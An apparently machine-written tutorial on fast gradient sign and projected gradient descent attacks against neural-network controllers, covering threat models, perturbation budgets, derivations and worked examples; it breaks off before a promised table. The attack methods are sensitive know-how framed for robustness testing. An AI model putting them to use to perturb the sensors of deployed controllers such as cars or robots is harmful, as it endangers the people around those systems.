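# Fast gradient sign and projected gradient descent attacks on neural-network controllers

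## Neural-network controllers and the perturbations an attacker is allowed

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) and projected gradient descent (PGD) compute a small change to a neural network's input that produces a large change in its output. FGSM makes the change in one step, while PGD takes several smaller steps and keeps the total change within a fixed limit. Both use the network's gradients, which measure how quickly its output changes as each input value changes. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced FGSM as an attack on image classifiers, and *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (Huang, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) then applied it to networks that play Atari video games. The survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes attacks like these, which alter a network's input, as among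 the most extensively studied threats to networks that choose actions.

A neural-network controller maps an observation, such as a camera image or a list of sensor readings, to an action. In reinforcement learning, where the controller learns by trial and error from numerical rewards, it is usually called a policy.

### The control loop

A controller runs in a closed loop. A camera, a set of sensors or a simulator turns the true state of the world into an observation, and the controller computes an action from it. The action changes the state, which leads to the next observation. Image classifiers differ because their answer to one picture has no effect on the next.

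The number of inputs a controller receives varies widely between tasks. Huang and colleagues' Atari controllers receive the last four screen images, converted to greyscale and shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels, for a total of 28,224 numbers between 0 and 1. The Farama Foundation's *Hopper*, a simulated one-legged robot that many researchers use to test controllers, supplies only eleven numbers: the height of the torso, four angles and six velocities. The controller outputs three torques every 0.008 seconds, one for each joint.

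Controllers also differ in the form of their output, which determines what an attack should try to increase. A deep Q-network (DQN) outputs one Q-value for each available action, an estimate of the total future reward if the controller takes that action now. The controller takes the action with the largest Q-value, so a perturbation that lowers the largest Q-value without pushing it below the second largest doesn't change the action.

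Other controllers for discrete actions output a probability for each action and sample one from that distribution. Huang and colleagues trained such controllers with the algorithms A3C and TRPO.

Robots mostly need continuous actions, such as torques. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) attacked two types of continuous controller. One, trained with the DDPG algorithm, is deterministic and outputs the action vector directly. The other, trained with PPO, outputs the mean of a Gaussian distribution from which it samples its action. The spread of that distribution does not depend on the observation. For both controllers, almost any change to the input shifts the action a little, so a tester has to measure how far the action moves and in which direction.

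### Adversarial examples and the gradient of the input

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a network that handled the original correctly gets the altered version wrong. Goodfellow and colleagues changed the pixel values of a photograph by about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record. GoogLeNet, an image classifier, then assigned the picture to a different class, although a person could not see the change. They explain that many small changes can add up to a large one. A unit in the network might multiply *n* inputs by weights of average size *m* and sum the products. If the attacker moves every input by ε, upwards where the weight is positive and downwards where it is negative, the sum grows by ε*mn*. With ε = 0.001, the growth is about 28*m* for the 28,224 inputs of an Atari controller and 0.011*m* for Hopper's eleven inputs.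 Random noise of the same size changes the sum far less because its contributions cancel on average. Deep networks are not linear, so the sum is only a guide, but it suggests why attacks on short sensor vectors tend to need larger changes than attacks on images.

In a deep network no single list of weights gives the right directions, and the attacker uses a gradient instead. Training uses gradients too, but of a different kind. Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, set the two side by side. In training, the update is

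θ ← θ − α ∇_θ L(f_θ(s), y)

where θ stands for the network's weights, s for the input, y for the desired output, L for a loss that measures the error, and α for the size of the step. The input stays fixed and the weights move. An attacker does the reverse: the weights stay fixed, and the attacker computes ∇_s L, the gradient with respect to the input. It has one entry per input value, so 28,224 entries for the Atari controller and eleven for Hopper. A positive entry means that a slight increase in that input raises the loss. Backpropagation, the procedure that supplies the weight gradient during training, supplies the input gradient as well. The attacker is also free to choose L, and the loss in this role is the attack loss: a quantity, computed from the controller's output, that the attack tries to increase.

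### What the attacker may change, and what the attacker knows

Let s be the clean observation. The attacker replaces it with a perturbed observation s′ from an allowed set B(s). The controller computes its action from s′, but the next state of the world depends on that action and the true current state. Zhang and colleagues formalize this as the state-adversarial Markov decision process. In their example, a car plans its route from GPS coordinates, and an error in the coordinates sends it into a wall, although the error did not change the true position of the car or the wall. The "attacker" need not be a person, because the same mathematics describes the worst error that a sensor of known accuracy could make, which is what many testers have in mind.

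The test needs the set B(s) because an attacker who could replace the observation with anything could show the controller an unrelated scene, and the result would not measure the controller's quality. Zhang and colleagues therefore define B(s) as a set of neighbours of s, close enough that the observation stays meaningful though no longer accurate.

Attackers can also perturb other parts of the control loop. Schott and colleagues classify attacks by what the attacker perturbs: the observation, the action after the controller has chosen it, the environment's state before or after it updates, or the rule that updates it. For example, when an autonomous car is about to change lanes, an attacker who makes a neighbouring car brake has changed the environment, and a perfect sensor would report the change. An attacker who alters only the measured distance to that car has changed the observation.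 Attacks on observations and actions are easy to program because the tester only edits a vector passed between functions, while the others require changes to the simulator. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also separates observation attacks from attacks on the dynamics, such as added forces or shifted physical parameters. A good result against one of these attacks is weak evidence about the others, because a controller that tolerates false readings may still fall over on a slippery floor.

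When testers use FGSM and PGD on controllers, they also do not alter the training data. The attacker interferes only while the trained controller is running, with its weights fixed.

What the attacker knows matters as much as what the attacker may change. A white-box attacker has the controller's architecture and weights and can compute the input gradient. A black-box attacker may know the architecture but lacks the weights, and so cannot compute that gradient. Huang and colleagues studied two black-box cases, both of which give the attacker access to the training environment, such as a game simulator. In the easier case, the attacker also knows the network's architecture, the training algorithm and its settings, but not the network's random initialization. In the harder case, the attacker does not know the algorithm or its settings either. In both cases, the attacker trains a substitute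 controller and computes perturbations on it, hoping that they transfer to the target. Someone testing their own controller has the weights and little reason not to use them, since a controller that withstands a black-box attack may still fail against a better-informed attacker.

### Measuring the size of a perturbation

Write η = s′ − s for the perturbation, with one entry η_i for each input value. Three measures of its size are in common use:

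- The L-infinity norm is the largest single change, max |η_i|.
- The L2 norm is the ordinary Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the η_i².
- The L1 norm is the total change, the sum of the |η_i|.

FGSM in its original form and PGD as testers most often run it on controllers use the L-infinity norm. The budget ε is then the largest change that the attacker may make to any single input value, and the allowed set is

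B(s) = { s′ : |s′_i − s_i| ≤ ε for every i }.

This set is a box centred on the clean observation. With two readings, s = (0.40, −0.10), and ε = 0.05, it is a square in which the first reading can lie anywhere from 0.35 to 0.45 and the second, independently, anywhere from −0.15 to −0.05. With three readings it is a cube, and with Hopper's eleven it is an eleven-dimensional box with 2,048 corners. At each corner, every reading has moved by the full budget. The square would be a disc under an L2 budget and a diamond under an L1 budget.

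The same ε permits very different changes under different norms. Huang and colleagues set their three limits so that changing every input value by ε would exactly reach each one. For an input of *d* values, this gives an L-infinity limit of ε, an L2 limit of ε√*d* and an L1 limit of ε*d*. With *d* = 28,224 and ε = 0.001, the L2 and L1 limits are 0.168 and about 28. An L1 attacker can therefore turn about 28 input values from black to white, while an L-infinity attacker can change no value by more than 0.001. In one Pong example, the L1 attack drew a false ball below the real one. With these limits, the set of allowed L-infinity perturbations lies inside the L2 set, which lies inside the L1 set. The L1 attacker has every option that the L-infinity attacker has and many more, so two results at the same ε are comparable only if they use the same norm.

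### Choosing ε for images

An ordinary digital image stores each pixel value as one of 256 levels, from 0 to 255. When a program rescales these values to run from 0 to 1, one level becomes 1/255, or about 0.0039. Multiplying ε by 255 therefore converts it into levels. An ε of 0.01 is about two and a half levels, and an ε of 0.001 is about a quarter of a level.

Storing an image in 8 bits rounds each pixel to the nearest whole level, which erases every change smaller than half a level, or 0.00196 on the 0 to 1 scale. For example, if an attacker raises a pixel from level 120 to 120.255, rounding returns it to 120. Huang and colleagues note that their perturbed inputs at ε = 0.001 become identical to the originals after conversion to 8 bits. Their attack still often cut a controller's score by half or more at that budget, because they added the perturbation after the image had become an array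 of real numbers. The experiment exposes a real sensitivity in the network, but an attacker who controls only the screen or an 8-bit camera feed could not deliver that perturbation. Zhang and colleagues set ε to 1/255 for their Atari controllers, which is one whole level, so 8-bit storage preserves it. When the budget is between half a level and a whole one, rounding can enlarge the change to a full level and exceed the budget. A tester who wants to model a digital camera can round s′ to whole levels and check that it is still within the budget before passing it to the controller.

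The conversion also depends on how the program scales its pixels, so a published ε means little without the input range. Goodfellow and colleagues altered a photograph with an ε of 0.007, which corresponds to one level after GoogLeNet converts pixels to real numbers. On a 0 to 1 scale, the same ε would be nearly two levels.

The perturbations an attacker can make also depend on where they enter the controller. The Atari input is a stack of four recent frames, so each frame appears in four successive observations. An attacker with access to the controller's memory could perturb the whole stack afresh at every step, changing the same frame differently in each of the four observations. An attacker tampering with the camera could alter only the newest frame, and that alteration would remain in the stack for the next three steps.

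### Choosing ε for sensor readings

Sensor readings have no common scale like the 256 levels of an image. Hopper's readings come in metres, radians, metres per second and radians per second. Hugging Face's *Decision Transformer model trained on expert trajectories sampled from the Gym Hopper* lists the standard deviation of each reading over recordings of a skilled controller. It is 0.045 radians for the torso angle and 5.8 radians per second for the angular velocity of the foot. If a tester applied ε = 0.075 to the raw values, the attacker could shift the torso angle by 1.7 standard deviations but the foot's angular velocity by only about a hundredth of one, so the result would mostly reflect the choice of units.

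The usual remedy is to divide each reading by its standard deviation and apply ε to the scaled values. Zhang and colleagues do this, with budgets from 0.05 for a two-legged walker to 1.5 for Reacher, a simulated arm; their budget for Hopper is 0.075. Multiplying ε by a reading's standard deviation converts the budget back to physical units. The table does this for Hopper with two sets of standard deviations. The second set comes from Hugging Face's *Decision Transformer model trained on medium-replay trajectories sampled from the Gym Hopper*. The robot in the medium-replay recordings is slower, with a mean forward speed of 1.4 metres per second against 2.6 in the expert recordings.

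| Reading | Standard deviation, expert recordings | Change allowed by ε = 0.075, expert scale | Change allowed by ε = 0.075, medium-replay scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torso height | 0.160 m | 0.012 m | 0.013 m |
| Torso angle | 0.045 rad | 0.0033 rad (0.19°) | 0.0048 rad (0.27°) |
| Thigh angle | 0.143 rad | 0.011 rad (0.61°) | 0.026 rad (1.48°) |
| Forward velocity | 0.590 m/s | 0.044 m/s | 0.079 m/s |
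| Thigh angular velocity | 2.02 rad/s | 0.15 rad/s | 0.11 rad/s |
| Foot angular velocity | 5.84 rad/s | 0.44 rad/s | 0.38 rad/s |

The budget for the thigh angle more than doubles from one set of recordings to the other, even with the same ε. For their DDPG controllers, Zhang and colleagues took the standard deviations from runs of their own unattacked baseline, so the physical sizes in the table only approximate theirs. For others to repeat a result, a tester has to publish the scaling factors along with ε. Comparisons between controllers can also mislead if each controller's own recordings set its scale, because a controller that moves more wildly has larger standard deviations and therefore faces a stronger attacker.

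Zhang and colleagues use ε = 0.3, measured in standard deviations, for a cart that balances a pole. In the Farama Foundation's *Inverted Pendulum*, an episode ends once the pole leans more than 0.2 radians from vertical. The standard deviation of the angle therefore cannot exceed 0.2 radians, and the attacker can shift the angle by at most 0.06 radians, or about 3.4 degrees. Misreading ε as 0.3 radians would make this sensible test look absurd, because the attacker could then report a falling pole as upright.

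Standard deviations put different sensors on a common scale, but they do not measure how wrong a sensor can be. A tester who knows the hardware can set a better budget from its error specification, with a separate limit ε_i for each reading. The box then has sides of different lengths, and the rest of the method stays the same.

### Valid ranges, untouched channels and impossible readings

The box can contain values that no input could take, such as a pixel value below 0. In the Farama Foundation's Pendulum task, the readings are the cosine and sine of a swinging rod's angle, each between −1 and 1, and its angular velocity, between −8 and 8. When the rod stands upright, the cosine is 1, so an attacker with ε = 0.05 on that reading may lower it to 0.95 but may not raise it to 1.05. The allowed set is therefore the part of the box within the valid range, and attack programs enforce this by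 clipping s′. The documentation for Hopper lists every reading as ranging from minus infinity to infinity, so the tester has to find realistic limits.

The attack should leave some channels unchanged. If a controller receives camera data over a network but reads its joint angles from sensors inside a sealed arm, a test of the network link should set ε_i to zero for the joint angles. An observation-only attack must also perturb only the copy of the observation that goes to the controller, while the simulator uses the true values to compute the reward and check for falls. Hopper's documentation defines a fall by entries of the observation, such as the height of the torso. If the simulator checked the perturbed values, the attacker could end an episode by reporting a fall that never happened.

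Even inside the valid ranges, a box lets an attacker change each reading independently, including readings that are physically related. For example, the squares of an angle's cosine and sine must add up to 1. When the pendulum rod is at 45 degrees, both readings are 0.707, and if an attacker raises both to 0.757, they no longer correspond to any angle. If the real sensor measures the angle and software computes the cosine and sine from it, the tester can avoid this problem by perturbing the angle and recomputing both readings.

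Hopper's velocities are the rates of change of its positions, and the same problem appears over time. On the expert scale, the attacker may report the thigh angle as 0.011 radians too low at one step and 0.011 radians too high at the next, 0.008 seconds later. These reports imply a spurious angular velocity of about 2.7 radians per second, but the attacker may shift the velocity reading by only 0.15. A simple consistency check could detect the contradiction, but an ordinary controller doesn't have one.

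Whether a tester should exclude physically impossible readings depends on where the attacker can intervene. Someone who can rewrite the numbers between the sensors and the controller can produce any point in the box, while a faulty or spoofed sensor may produce only some of them. Since the box contains every physically consistent reading within the budget, the worst case over the box is at least as bad as the worst case over consistent readings. A controller that withstands every perturbation in the box is therefore safe against both attackers. If the controller fails at some s′, the tester still has to check whether a real sensor could produce that reading.

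## The fast gradient sign method

FGSM finds the perturbation that would raise the attack loss the most if the loss were a linear function of the observation. It needs one forward pass and one backward pass through the controller, so a tester can run it at every step of an episode.

### Deriving the step

Let g = ∇_s L(s) be the gradient of the attack loss at the clean observation. For a small perturbation η, a first-order Taylor expansion gives

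L(s + η) ≈ L(s) + g·η = L(s) + Σ g_i η_i

The attacker cannot change L(s), so the task is to make the sum as large as possible while keeping every |η_i| at or below ε. Each η_i appears in only one term and has its own limit, so the attacker can choose the entries one at a time. Where g_i is positive, the best choice is +ε. Where g_i is negative, it is −ε. Either way the term contributes ε|g_i|, and the whole solution is

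η = ε sign(g), s′ = s + ε sign(g)

The predicted rise in the loss is ε Σ|g_i|, or ε times the L1 norm of the gradient. If g_i is zero, its sign is zero and that input does not change. Otherwise, the size of g_i does not affect how far the input moves, so multiplying the loss by a positive constant leaves the perturbation unchanged.

If each reading has its own budget ε_i, the step becomes η_i = ε_i sign(g_i). After clipping to the valid range, the perturbation is still the best one for the linearised loss, because the entries do not interact. Clipping is optional in the CleverHans attack library (Papernot, Faghri and colleagues, 2016, *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library*), so a tester has to switch it on.

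### A controller with four inputs

Suppose a controller with weights w = (0.5, 1, 2, 1.5) pushes a cart right when the score w·s is positive and left otherwise. For the clean observation s = (0.2, −0.1, 0.05, 0.3), the score is 0.10 − 0.10 + 0.10 + 0.45 = 0.55, so the controller pushes right.

An attacker who wants to change the action uses the negative of the score as the attack loss, so g = −w. All four weights are positive, so FGSM lowers every reading by ε and the score falls by 5ε. The action changes once ε exceeds 0.55/5 = 0.11. With ε = 0.12, the controller receives (0.08, −0.22, −0.07, 0.18), computes a score of −0.05 and pushes left. Because this controller is linear, the Taylor expansion is exact and no perturbation with a budget below 0.11 can change the action. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that FGSM is also exact for logistic regression, a linear classifier.

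The box around s has 16 corners, one for each pattern of signs. At ε = 0.12, only the corner that lowers all four readings flips the decision. If the reading with the smallest weight rises while the other three fall, the score drops by 0.48 instead of 0.60 and stays positive at 0.07. A tester who chose the signs at random would find the failure one time in 16.

### L2 and L1 budgets

Changing the norm changes the shape of the allowed set and therefore the best perturbation. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) state in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* that, in general, when the budget limits the L_p norm of the perturbation, the predicted rise in the loss is the budget times the L_q norm of the gradient, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. The table applies this rule to the four-input controller, using the matched limits of Huang and colleagues (ε,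 ε√*d* and ε*d*).

| Norm and limit | Best perturbation | Predicted rise in loss | Score at ε = 0.12 | Smallest ε that flips the action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity, ε | ε sign(g) | ε Σ\|g_i\| | −0.05 | 0.110 |
| L2, ε√*d* | ε√*d* · g / ‖g‖₂ | ε√*d* · ‖g‖₂ | −0.11 | 0.100 |
| L1, ε*d* | the whole budget on the input with the largest \|g_i\| | ε*d* · max \|g_i\| | −0.41 | 0.069 |

The L2 attacker moves each reading in proportion to its weight. The L1 attacker changes only the third reading, lowering it by 0.48. In an image, pixel values must stay between 0 and 1, so Huang and colleagues push the pixel with the largest gradient to its limit, then the pixel with the next largest, and so on until the total change reaches the allowed amount.

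### The targeted version

A targeted attack seeks a particular action a\*. The attacker picks a loss that is small when the controller prefers a\*, and steps down the gradient instead of up:

s′ = s − ε sign(∇_s L(s, a\*))

With only two actions, as in the cart example, aiming for "left" and aiming for "anything but right" give the same perturbation. With more actions they usually give different ones, because the perturbation that most weakens one action may strengthen an action other than the target.

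Some target classes are harder to reach than others. Goodfellow and colleagues started from random noise and took one gradient step to make a small image classifier assign it a chosen class. This worked every time when the chosen class was frog or truck, but only 24.7% of the time when it was airplane. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, also found that the target mattered a great deal for classifiers with 10 to 30 classes. On average, their targeted attacks needed only modestly larger perturbations than untargeted ones, and the gap was smaller for larger images.

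### Why random noise is a weak substitute

If a tester adds +ε or −ε to each input at random, the change in a linear output averages zero, with a standard deviation of ε√(Σw_i²). FGSM changes the same output by εΣ|w_i|. When all *d* weights are equal, FGSM's change is √*d* times that standard deviation. For the 28,224 inputs of an Atari controller, this ratio is 168, so random noise will never come close to FGSM's change in practice. Unequal weights lower the ratio somewhat; for the four-input controller, it is 1.8 instead of 2.

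For Hopper's eleven readings, the ratio is only 3.3. One in 2,048 random sign patterns matches FGSM exactly, and a thousand random patterns will almost certainly include one that matches at least ten of the eleven signs. If the weights are equal, that pattern produces at least 82% of FGSM's effect. Random search is therefore a reasonable cross-check for short sensor vectors but nearly useless for images.

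*Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies* (Kos and Song, 2017) compared random noise with FGSM on a controller that plays Pong from images of 42 by 42 pixels. Random noise between 0 and 0.02 on every pixel did little harm, but noise between 0 and 0.05 did a lot. FGSM succeeded with ε at 0.001 and 0.005. A linear output with 1,764 equal weights would give a ratio of 42 between the effects of FGSM and random noise of the same size, so a gap of this order is not surprising. The match is rough because the noise in the paper is never negative and so also brightens the image.

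### The first results, and the linear explanation

Goodfellow and colleagues first tried FGSM on small, now outdated classifiers. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with ε = 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, a softmax classifier without hidden layers misclassified 99.9% of the altered images. A maxout network, a deeper model, misclassified 89.4% of them, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong predictions. This ε is large, but MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white, and people can still read the altered digits.

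Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks are vulnerable to such a crude calculation because they are too linear. An earlier suggestion was that deep networks are extremely nonlinear, with rare pockets of error scattered among the inputs. Designers favour units such as the ReLU, which passes positive values unchanged and outputs zero otherwise, because nearly linear networks are easy to train. As evidence, Goodfellow's group moved one digit along its FGSM direction and plotted the maxout network's class scores. The scores followed long straight segments, and the wrong answers filled a broad continuous stretch rather than isolated pockets.

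Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, objected to the argument from dimension because adding inputs increases the clean score as well as the effect of the perturbation, so the ratio can stay the same. When they enlarged MNIST digits from 28 by 28 to 200 by 200 pixels, a linear classifier was no easier to fool. They also built two classes of images, one with a black right half and one with a white right half, for which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples, because an attacker has to turn the right half visibly grey to change its answer. Since linearity alone is therefore not enough to produce adversarial examples, they proposed that these arise when the boundary between classes tilts along directions in which the data hardly vary, until it lies very close to the data.

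Simon-Gabriel and colleagues defended the idea that dimension matters, but they found that the effect of a signed step grows with √*d*, not *d*, because standard initialization scales a unit's weights by 1/√*d*. The effect is therefore about 51 times larger, not 2,566 times, for an Atari controller with 28,224 inputs than for Hopper with 11. The proof covers networks before training. In experiments on photographs enlarged from 32 to 256 pixels a side, trained networks followed the same rule, except that strong training against attacks weakened and eventually removed the dependence on dimension. Tanay and Griffin's linear classifier was also fairly strongly regularised, which may be why enlarging the digits made no difference to it.

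Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues shrank high-resolution images to avoid artificial enlargement. As image size increased from 64 to 400 pixels a side, the mean squared perturbation needed to fool the network on 90% of images fell by a factor of about 6 on one dataset and over 20 on another, even for the most robust network at each size. A strict √*d* rule would predict a factor of 39. Dimension clearly matters in practice, but the researchers leave open whether the cause is the geometry of the data or the design of the networks.

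Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) gave the most direct evidence against the linear explanation in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*. A ReLU network is made of linear pieces, and they computed exactly where the straight line from an image to its FGSM version passes from one piece to the next. The line crossed many pieces, and more than a line in a random direction did, with a median ratio of 1.36 for normally trained networks on one of their two datasets. Averaged along the line, the gradient differed from the gradient at the clean image by more than 250%.

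This refutes the claim that a clean image and its adversarial version lie on the same linear piece. It also weakens Huang and colleagues' explanation for FGSM's success, that networks learn surprisingly large linear pieces. Sotoudeh and Thakur acknowledge that the explanation could still hold if the gradient were only roughly constant, and they offer the 250% figure as evidence against that version too. The figure is less decisive here because FGSM works whenever the loss rises on balance between s and s′. A gradient that grew to three and a half times its length without changing direction would also differ by 250%, and it would make the step more damaging than predicted.

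Other results suggest that the first-order component is large. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained many networks by different methods and found that the average size of the input gradient predicted almost exactly how vulnerable each network was, at a budget of 0.5% of the pixel range. *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2021) proved that one step along the gradient flips the sign of such a network's output, with a perturbation about 1/√*d* as long as the input, or 0.6% of its length for 28,224 inputs. These networks are untrained, so the proof shows that the weakness can exist before training but gives little information about how training changes it.

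The dispute is still open. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) credits Goodfellow and colleagues with the first account of this kind, then proposes another, based on the high dimension of the set of inputs that a network classifies as the same thing. A tester can use FGSM without resolving the dispute, because a perturbation that changes the action is a real failure whatever its cause, though an attack that leaves the action unchanged is harder to interpret.

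### Where one step fails

FGSM always moves the full distance ε, using a gradient measured at the start, so it can overshoot if the loss curves. Suppose a step of size *t* in the FGSM direction changes the loss by *t* − 10*t*². The loss peaks at *t* = 0.05 and then falls. With ε = 0.12, FGSM produces an observation with a slightly lower loss than the clean one, which is worse for the attacker, although a step of 0.05 in the same direction would have raised the loss.

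The sign function makes this worse because it moves an input with a tiny gradient as far as one with a large gradient, even though the tiny gradient contributes negligibly to the predicted gain. If that gradient changes sign early in the step, the rest of the input's movement reduces the attacker's gain.

Kos and Song mapped the actions of their Pong controller across a plane of inputs through one clean frame, with the FGSM direction along one axis and a random direction along the other. The map was a patchwork of different actions, even after they merged buttons with the same effect in the game. A full-length FGSM step can therefore pass through a region where the action changes and end in one where it has changed back. Some of this variation may be sampling noise, since the controller picks its actions at random and they plotted the most common of only seven draws at each point.

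A tester can detect overshooting by running FGSM at several values of ε up to the budget, then keep the perturbation with the highest loss. A larger box contains every smaller one, so the true worst-case loss cannot fall as ε grows. If FGSM's loss does fall, the attack has missed a stronger perturbation inside the larger box. Projected gradient descent takes several smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one.

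FGSM fails completely when the gradient is exactly zero. For example, suppose a controller brakes with force max(0, s − 0.3), where s is a single reading. At s = 0.25 the controller does not brake, and small changes in s have no effect, so the gradient is zero and FGSM does not change the reading. Yet raising the reading by 0.12 would make the controller brake with a force of 0.07. In image controllers the failure can be partial. *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2021) shows FGSM perturbations for a DQN that plays Pong, with grey patches where the gradient is zero and the attack changed no pixels.

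The choice of loss can also make the whole gradient vanish. A very small change to the input almost never changes which of a DQN's Q-values is the largest. Huang and colleagues found that a loss computed from the chosen action alone therefore has a zero gradient for almost all inputs, so they converted the Q-values into probabilities before computing the loss. For continuous actions, the squared distance between the perturbed and the clean action also has a zero gradient at the clean observation, because the distance is at its minimum there. In either case FGSM returns the clean observation and the controller appears robust, so a tester should check how many entries of g are zero before trusting the result.

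## Projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the FGSM step with a smaller step size, recomputing the gradient each time. If a step leaves the allowed set, PGD moves the observation back to the nearest allowed point. Each step takes as much computation as one FGSM attack, so a 20-step attack takes about 20 times as long.

### The algorithm

The tester chooses a budget ε, a step size α and a number of steps K, and then proceeds as follows:

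1. Draw a random change between −ε and ε for each input value, add these changes to the clean observation s, and clip the result to the valid range. This is the random start, s⁽⁰⁾.
2. Compute the gradient g of the attack loss at the current point s⁽ᵏ⁾.
3. Move every input value by α in the direction of its gradient's sign: z = s⁽ᵏ⁾ + α sign(g).
4. Project z onto the allowed set B(s), which gives s⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾.
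5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the attack has taken K steps.
6. Return the point with the highest attack loss among all those visited, including the start.

PGD reduces to FGSM when α = ε, K = 1 and there is no random start. A targeted attack subtracts the signed step instead of adding it.

The attack is called descent even though it raises the loss, because optimisation textbooks usually state problems as minimisation. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) describe it as projected gradient descent on the negative of the loss, and lowering −L is the same as raising L. Textbook gradient descent moves in proportion to the gradient, whereas this attack, like FGSM, uses only the gradient's sign. Mądry and colleagues note that this makes the step size easier to choose.

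Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio had already published nearly the same procedure, the "basic iterative method", in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016). It starts at the clean image, changes each pixel by one level out of 256 per step, and clips after every step. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) credits Mądry's group with pointing out that this method is equivalent to PGD with an L-infinity budget. The remaining difference is that Mądry's group chose the starting point at random.

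Papers on controllers do not always distinguish between the two names. Korkmaz (2021), in *Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies*, describes the iterative method with its clean start and says it is also known as PGD. Nie, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *Improve Robustness of Reinforcement Learning against Observation Perturbations*, also start their PGD attack at the clean observation. It therefore helps to check where the attack started when reading a PGD result for a controller.

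### Projection onto the box

Projecting a point z onto the allowed set means finding the allowed point closest to z in Euclidean distance. With an L-infinity budget, the allowed set is a box, l_i ≤ s′_i ≤ u_i for every i, and the projection minimises

Σ (s′_i − z_i)²

Each s′_i appears in only one term and has its own limits, so the terms can be minimised one at a time. If z_i lies between l_i and u_i, then s′_i = z_i makes the term zero. If z_i is above u_i, the term shrinks as s′_i rises towards z_i, so the best allowed value is u_i. By the same argument, the best value is l_i when z_i is below l_i. In all three cases

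s′_i = min(u_i, max(l_i, z_i))

which is ordinary clipping, applied to each input value separately.

The valid input range is also a box. If reading i must lie between a_i and b_i, it satisfies both the budget and the range when it lies between max(s_i − ε, a_i) and min(s_i + ε, b_i). These limits define another box, which always contains the clean observation, so a single clip to them is the exact projection. Kurakin and colleagues use such a clip for pixels between 0 and 255. With a budget of 8 levels, a pixel originally at 250 stays between 242 and 255.

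An L2 budget needs a different projection. If the perturbation η is longer than the limit r, the nearest allowed perturbation is η · r/‖η‖₂, which shrinks every entry by the same factor. For example, if a step takes a perturbation of two readings to (1.25, −0.45), measured in units of the limit, clipping to the box gives (1, −0.45), while projecting onto the disc gives (0.94, −0.34). An L2 attack also steps along g/‖g‖₂ instead of sign(g).

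Projecting onto the overlap of a disc and a valid range is harder than projecting onto the overlap of two boxes. Suppose the disc is centered at the origin with radius 1, the valid range limits the first entry to at most 0.6, and a step lands on (2, 2). Shrinking and then clipping gives (0.6, 0.71), while clipping and then shrinking gives (0.29, 0.96). Both points are allowed, but the nearest allowed point is (0.6, 0.8). Applying the two operations in turn therefore respects the limits but does not generally give the exact projection.

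### A worked example with two readings

Let d₁ and d₂ be the changes to two sensor readings in units of ε, so that each may range from −1 to 1. Suppose the attack loss, relative to its value at the clean observation, is

L = d₁ + d₂ − 3d₁d₂

with gradient (1 − 3d₂, 1 − 3d₁). Raising either reading alone increases the loss, but raising both together eventually reduces it. If one reading is fixed, L is a straight line in the other, so the maximum over the box must lie at a corner. The loss is −1 at (1, 1), −5 at (−1, −1), and 3 at both (1, −1) and (−1, 1).

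The gradient at the clean observation is (1, 1), so FGSM moves to (1, 1) and lowers the loss to −1. Smaller steps should prevent this overshoot.

PGD from the clean observation does only slightly better. With α = 0.25, the first step reaches (0.25, 0.25), where L = 0.3125 and the gradient is (0.25, 0.25). The second step reaches (0.5, 0.5), where L = 0.25 and the gradient is (−0.5, −0.5). The third step returns to (0.25, 0.25), and the attack then alternates between these two points. The two readings start equal and always receive the same step, so the attack can never leave the diagonal d₁ = d₂, where the loss is at most 1/3. A smaller α brings the loss closer to 1/3, but it cannot reach 3. The algorithm returns the best point rather than the last because the last can have a lower loss than an earlier one, as it does here after an even number of steps.

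A random start breaks the symmetry. The table follows PGD with the same step size from (0.3, −0.2).

| Step | Gradient before the step | Signed step lands on | Position after projection | L | Clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | (0.30, −0.20) | 0.28 | – |
| 1 | (1.60, 0.10) | (0.55, 0.05) | (0.55, 0.05) | 0.52 | none |
| 2 | (0.85, −0.65) | (0.80, −0.20) | (0.80, −0.20) | 1.08 | none |
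| 3 | (1.60, −1.40) | (1.05, −0.45) | (1.00, −0.45) | 1.90 | d₁ |
| 4 | (2.35, −2.00) | (1.25, −0.70) | (1.00, −0.70) | 2.40 | d₁ |
| 5 | (3.10, −2.00) | (1.25, −0.95) | (1.00, −0.95) | 2.90 | d₁ |
| 6 | (3.85, −2.00) | (1.25, −1.20) | (1.00, −1.00) | 3.00 | d₁ and d₂ |

The first step still raises both readings. It takes d₁ past 1/3, where the gradient for d₂ turns negative, so the second step raises d₁ and lowers d₂. From the third step on, clipping holds d₁ at its limit while d₂ continues to fall. The attack reaches the true maximum after six steps, and further steps would leave it there.

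### Choosing the step size and the number of steps

Each input can move a total distance of at most αK. An input that starts at the clean observation must move ε to reach a face of the box, while one that starts at a random point may have to move up to 2ε, from one face to the opposite one. If αK is smaller than the distance required, the attack cannot use the whole budget, and the controller looks more robust than it is. It helps to make αK somewhat larger than this distance, because each step in the wrong direction takes another step to undo.

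The table compares published settings, with α divided by ε to put images and sensor readings on the same scale. CIFAR-10 is a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes.

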